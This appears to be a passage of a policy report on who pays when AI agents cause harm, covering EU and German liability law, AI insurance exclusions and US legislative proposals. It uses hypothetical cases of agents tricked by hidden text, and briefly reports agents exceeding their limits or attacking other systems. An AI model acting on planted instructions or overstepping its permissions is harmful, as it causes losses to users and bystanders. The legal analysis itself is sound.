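Suppose Emil has asked Katrin to look after his bank account while he is in hospital. She connects her agent to it, and the hidden text makes the agent send €60,000 of his savings to a thief. The people, software and mistakes are otherwise the same.

Emil now has no claim under the Directive against the model provider or the vendor, because his loss is purely economic. He also loses everything that comes with such a claim, including Article 9 disclosure, the presumptions and joint liability. The companies' combined share, which was €30,000 in the flood, falls to zero.

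Germany's main negligence provision does not cover purely financial loss either, and Emil's other claims are uncertain. He could argue that Katrin broke an agreement to manage his money, but she might answer that she was only doing a neighbour a favour. If he wins, she could owe the whole €60,000. EU payment law normally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment, but Emil's bank could argue that he had authorised Katrin to use the account and that the agent was her tool.

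How money is lost can also matter. If an agent deletes the only copy of the key to a private cryptocurrency wallet, it has destroyed private data. Article 6(2) covers all material losses that result from such damage, so the owner could arguably claim the value of the coins. If the agent instead sends the coins to a thief, it has destroyed no data, and the loss looks like any other theft of money.

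### Household insurance

Emil would probably claim first on his own contents insurance. If his insurer pays, it can take over his claims against the companies and, under national law, against Katrin. The lawsuit might then be between insurers, which have more experience with technical evidence than Emil does.

Katrin may have personal liability insurance, as most German households do. Such policies typically cover accidental damage to other people's property, so hers could pay her share of the flood damage unless an exclusion applies. Fortune lists common exclusions in US personal liability insurance, including business-related claims, damage to the policyholder's own household, and libel and slander. Similar terms would exclude claims arising from the translator's work, damage to Katrin's own flat, and a defamatory post by a hobbyist's agent. Fortune reports that many insurance professionals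 recommend at least $300,000 to $500,000 of cover, which would be ample for one flooded flat.

### Business insurance and the AI exclusions

Businesses have traditionally relied on insurance policies that do not mention AI but may cover an AI-related loss because nothing excludes it. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, September 2026) reported that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI and that this could lead to disputed claims.

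Insurers worry that one mistake could cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose a model update makes heating agents easier to fool, and a criminal exploits this to flood 1,000 flats in one night, causing €60,000 of damage to each and €60 million in total. A provider with a 30% share would ultimately bear €18 million, but under joint liability it might first have to pay the full €60 million. Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have little loss history from which to price such risks.

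Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes these exclusions and an earlier one from the insurer Berkley.

| Exclusion | What it removes | A claim it could affect |
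|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | A campsite's agent overheats a cabin and burns a guest |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | A company's agent publishes false accusations |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work | A heating company's agent floods a customer's home |
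| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion (2025) | Claims about using or developing AI, under policies for directors, professional mistakes and fiduciaries | A consultant's agent gives a client invented figures |

According to Lyons, CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that can create content or responses, including text and code. The definition probably covers the model inside an agent, because the commands it issues are text or code. A thermostat that follows fixed rules would not count.

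The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that could cause many disputes. Suppose the campsite's agent correctly sets the heating to 20 degrees, but a faulty valve keeps heating the cabin. The insurer could argue that the burn would not have happened without the agent's command, and the campsite could answer that the valve caused it. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. In July, Insurance Journal found no leading case on the new wording.

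It is also unclear how many businesses have these exclusions in their policies. Rough Notes, an insurance trade magazine, names AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE among the insurers that have developed wording to restrict AI claims. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt exclusions quickly, though she said some may charge a higher premium instead. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Because so much ordinary work now involves AI, a broad exclusion could leave a business with far less cover than it expects.

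Cyber insurance may not fill the gap. Rooprai and Saini (2026) explain in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that most cyber policies assume a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. An agent that deletes a company's files with valid permissions may cause the same loss without a break-in. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policies for such cases. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist cover for AI risks such as poor model performance and false output, but a business would need to check whether it includes physical damage caused by an agent.

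Exclusions can also affect people who never bought the policy. If an exclusion leaves the small vendor in Katrin's case uninsured, the vendor may be unable to pay its €12,000 share. Under joint liability, Katrin and the model provider, or their insurers, must cover whatever the vendor can't pay. If each party owes only its own share, Emil loses that money.

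## Who should pay: the competing proposals

Under the current rules, Emil's claim against the model provider depends on whether the agent floods his flat or gives away his savings, and the claim by the man in Porto depends on whether a company sold the code. Many legislators and scholars want to change rules like these, but they disagree about whether developers, users or insurers should pay, and whether liability should depend on who was careless.

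### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge each loss to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent such losses.

Suppose 10,000 people use a file-organising agent that a company gives away to attract customers. Each year, one user in 500 has an agent that deletes a bystander's files, and the average loss is €5,000. That makes 20 accidents and €100,000 of damage a year, or €10 per user. Two precautions are available:

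- The company can add a prompt that appears before the agent deletes many files. This costs the company €6,000 a year, and answering the prompts takes each user about €1 worth of time. It prevents 80% of the damage.
- Each user can spend an hour studying and testing the settings. This takes €15 worth of time per user and prevents 90% of the damage.

The prompt costs €16,000 in total and saves €80,000. Careful set-up prevents more accidents and saves €90,000, but it costs €150,000, so it is not worth the effort.

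| Who pays for the damage | Does the company add the prompt? | Yearly cost of accidents and precautions | Losses left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the victims | No | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Users, even if careful | No | €100,000 | €0 |
| The company, even if careful | Yes | €36,000 | €0 |
| Whoever was careless | Yes | €36,000 | €20,000 |

Making users pay compensates the victims but doesn't prevent harm, because a user would rather risk €10 than spend €15 to reduce that risk to €1. The 10,000 users could each give the company 60 cents to add the prompt, but strangers are unlikely to organise this.

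Usually more than one party can reduce the risk. Suppose that, once the prompt exists, a user can halve the remaining €2 risk by limiting the agent to one folder, which takes 50 cents' worth of time. If the company pays for every accident, users have no financial reason to do this. A rule that lets the company recover money from careless users would give both sides a reason to act, if someone can prove what the user did.

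Liability also affects how much people use their agents. Someone who runs an agent all night for trivial tasks creates more risk than someone who uses it once a week. A company that gives its software away can hardly charge heavy users more, which is an argument for making users bear some of the cost.

Courts do not have figures like these for real agents, but they can still ask who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. For a default setting, that is usually whoever writes the code, while for a decision to connect an agent to a neighbour's bank account, it is the user.

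### When the maintainer has no money

Now suppose that Inês, the student in Lisbon, maintains the agent without pay, and that victims could collect only €2,000 from her. The prompt is still the cheapest precaution. But being liable for €100,000 would deter her no more than being liable for €2,000, and adding the prompt would take €6,000 worth of work. She would probably leave the default alone or take the project down. If the agent is worth €30 a year to each user, taking it down would cost users €300,000 to prevent €100,000 of damage.

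Making her liable only for carelessness does not solve this problem, because the most she can lose is still €2,000. Lawmakers could require less of her, such as a warning on the download page, and could also find somebody else to pay the victims. An open-source project has an advantage here because a sponsor or an annoyed user can write the prompt and offer it to her.

### Strict liability for developers

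The argument for making developers pay even if they were careful runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer can protect everyone with one change, and usually knows more than its users about how its system fails.
2. Nobody has settled what careful AI development involves, so victims often cannot prove carelessness.
3. A developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if no court has thought of that precaution.

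Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the US Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes a narrower proposal from the same hearing. It would cover developers and deployers, but only for serious injury or death linked to a cyber incident, so Emil could not use it for a flood or a theft.

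Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation) makes a detailed case against strict liability. It argues that negligence takes better account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. Inês is an extreme example, because strict liability would make her pay for all the damage while her users receive nearly all the benefit. The same problem affects a company that releases a model's weights for anyone to use, though less severely if the release brings in customers.

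Supporters of strict liability can reply that the rule needs to cover only commercial suppliers, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does. A company can add €2 to its price to cover the remaining accidents. That is a good answer for paid products, but it does not help people harmed by free software. Ramakrishnan also lists open-source release among the activities that product liability may not cover.

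Developer liability mostly benefits private users, because victims can sue someone with more money. Users who change the code can be less sure of this benefit, since they may then count as developers themselves.

### No-fault liability for whoever runs the agent

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, would treat anyone who deploys a model as if they had taken its actions themselves. It argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility, because that party then invests in safety instead of paperwork. The post assumes this party is the deployer. Under its proposal, OpenAI would be liable for its test agents, and a private individual would be liable for a DeepSeek model they run at home. Inês would owe nothing for an agent that somebody else runs.

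The assumption is reasonable for a company that runs its own model, but doubtful for a home user, who may have no easy way to prevent the accident. The post also leaves unclear who is responsible when an agent's framework runs on Katrin's computer but the model runs in a data centre. It would probably be the model provider, because the post focuses on who deploys the model.

There is still a case for making the user compensate a harmed bystander. Unlike the bystander, the user chose to run the agent and benefits from it. One commenter compares this to farmers' strict liability for damage their animals do, which applies even if someone else could have prevented the damage at lower cost.

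The post goes much further by including criminal liability and counting the AI's intent as the deployer's. Another commenter objects that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The author replies that companies would mostly face fines and that the law could be more lenient with individuals. Even so, if someone like Andrew, who asked for a gym class, had run the model himself, he could have been guilty of hacking because of what it intended. The civil part of the proposal does not depend on the criminal part.

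### Negligence with clearer duties

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it can adapt to models that do many different jobs, but wants courts to change it in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty of care for economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, if a model does something close to a crime or intentional wrong, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

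Under these changes, the person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist would not need to find the flaw in the model's training, because cancelling a stranger's booking resembles what a human hacker does. The case of the translator's €4,000 is harder because her agent was tricked, and a human assistant tricked the same way would be a victim of fraud rather than a thief.

Negligence liability gives a company a reason not to test its model for dangers, because the results could later help to prove that it was careless. Under no-fault liability, ignorance is no defence, which a commenter on the forum post sees as a major advantage. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort liability in general to discourage research into new risks, and concludes that the leading developers also need regulation before harm occurs.

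Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by requiring specific safeguards in agents. Obvious candidates are a confirmation prompt before large deletions, a stop button that works without the model, and logs that last longer than a day. The objection is that fixed lists become outdated. A law could instead require a result, such as giving users a real chance to stop an irreversible action.

A private user would then pay only for skipping precautions worth taking. An unpaid maintainer can follow a short list of duties more easily than a general instruction to be reasonable.

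### Leaving it to contracts

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, suggests bringing back contracts as the main way to divide losses from the commercial use of agents. AI systems would negotiate the terms for both sides. A florist might get generous cover from the AI company, and a hospital much less, because mistakes there are more dangerous. Participating companies would receive a shield against tort claims.

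Ball argues that the parties to a contract can divide foreseeable risks better than a court can, and that a payment promised in the contract is better for customers than an uncertain lawsuit. This makes some sense for a company that buys an agent from a single supplier. Ball thinks contracts are not enough for the most serious catastrophes, and suggests narrow technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power.

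The main problem, as a reader of the essay points out, is that an injured bystander has no contract with the AI company. Ball replies that the contracts could include compensation for third parties and that legislators could set minimum terms. Terms strict enough to protect Emil would make the system much like compulsory insurance. Under weaker terms, the shield would take away his best claim and give him little in return.

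The proposal would do little for private users, since it addresses commercial use. It also gives no obvious role to Inês, who does not negotiate with the people who download her code and could not afford to promise them compensation.

### Immunity for audits, or compulsory insurance

Ball also discusses two compromises. AI companies could accept a regulator in exchange for immunity or firm limits on their liability. Alternatively, a safe harbour could protect companies that met recognised best practices from lawsuits, while others could ignore the practices and risk being sued. The argument for these compromises is that checks before release can prevent harm, and that companies will accept the checks if they know what they get in return. Ball worries about political influence on a regulator and expects courts to erode the boundaries of any safe harbour.

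Immunity also has a weakness for agents that users assemble themselves. An auditor can check the framework as the maintainers release it, but not every combination of it with a stranger's skill and a compressed model. If an unaudited combination deletes a neighbour's files, it is unclear why the framework's certificate should block the neighbour's claim. Inês probably could not pay for an audit, so immunity could protect funded projects but not volunteers.

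Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that the defendant can pay the victim. It could also fix the problem with making users liable. In the file-deletion example, ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be €10 a year with the old default and €2 with the prompt. Seeing the difference would give users a reason to choose the safer agent, which would put pressure on its rivals without anyone having to organise 10,000 people.

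Compulsory insurance for users would be hard to enforce because agents run at home have no equivalent of a car's number plate to show who runs them. Insurers that now exclude AI from their policies may also be reluctant to offer the cover. A legislature could begin by requiring it only for agents that control payments or physical equipment, or it could require household liability policies to cover agents. Compulsory cover for users seems more promising than compulsory cover for every developer, because it costs Inês nothing and a private user could pay for it in small amounts.

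### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have kept liability based on fault. If a claimant proved that someone had been careless, a court could in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused what the AI did. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

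The presumption would have applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Inês would still have owed nothing unless someone proved she was careless.

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists and the Greens want a new law, while the centre-right wants less regulation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

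Both sides overstated their case. The Product Liability Directive already treats a company's defective agent much like a defective charger, at least for injuries, property and private data. But the AI Act gives injured people no general right to compensation, so it cannot cover the stolen money and business losses that the directive leaves out. Without a new text, nobody can say how a revived law would affect private users, or whether it would keep an exemption for unpaid maintainers.

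### The contest in Washington

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". But existing law does not clearly make them liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no one would be liable.

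Members of Congress have proposed several changes. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.
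- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would give AI developers a duty of care, as Roll Call (2026) reported.
- The AI AGENT Act would give consumers' agents access to large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it then went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Hawley announced it on 29 September. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse described it a day later as still planned.
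- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

| Approach | Probable effect on a private user | Probable effect on an unpaid maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, as the White House prefers | Liable if careless | Unclear duty of care |
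| AI LEAD Act | May have to pay in place of an insolvent developer | Strictly liable for defects |
| Blackburn's draft | Little direct change | A duty of care, if the maintainer counts as an AI developer |
| AI AGENT Act | May have to register, with no new rule on losses | May have to register if the project "offers" an agent |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for reckless use; criminal penalties for using an agent to hack | Liable for reckless design, if the law covers individuals |
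| CLAIM Act | Victims may sue the developer instead | Liable despite taking care, unless the law exempts free software |

The Hawley–Murphy bill uses the word "reckless", which normally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a hobbyist who misunderstood a setting would probably not be liable. Andrew would be more likely to be liable, because he had already seen his agent get around one limit. Stanciuc describes the test for developers as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to ordinary negligence.

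The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would apply directly to developers who cannot pay. It has no exemption for open-source software, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who codes an AI system for others to use. Inês would be strictly liable for defects, and the disclaimer in her licence would probably be unenforceable. Before offering her software in the United States, she would also have to name a permanent US resident to receive legal papers for her. The bill covers financial harm, so an American in the translator's position could claim for stolen money if a defect caused the loss.

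If the developer is insolvent, the bill allows a court to make the deployer liable to the same extent, and "deployer" includes someone who uses AI for personal purposes. An American hobbyist could therefore have to pay for a defect in Inês's code, then seek reimbursement from Inês, a student with €2,000. This would help the victim, but the hobbyist may have had no easy way to prevent the harm. Without insurance, the rule mainly moves the loss from the victim to another unlucky private person.

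Warner's June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), raises a different problem because it counts a user who operates an agent on their own behalf as a "provider". Such a user would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before the agent could use the interfaces that large platforms must offer. The draft also requires the agent to act with care, keep records and avoid foreseeable harm to its user, and nobody can waive these duties. They make sense for a company that runs an agent for customers, but a hobbyist is both provider and user, so she would be promising the government to protect herself.

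The bill does not specify who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The firm also notes that the bill does not address agents that work through the user's own browser. A hobbyist might therefore avoid registration by having the agent use the website through her browser, but she would still have no new protection against an unexpectedly expensive booking.
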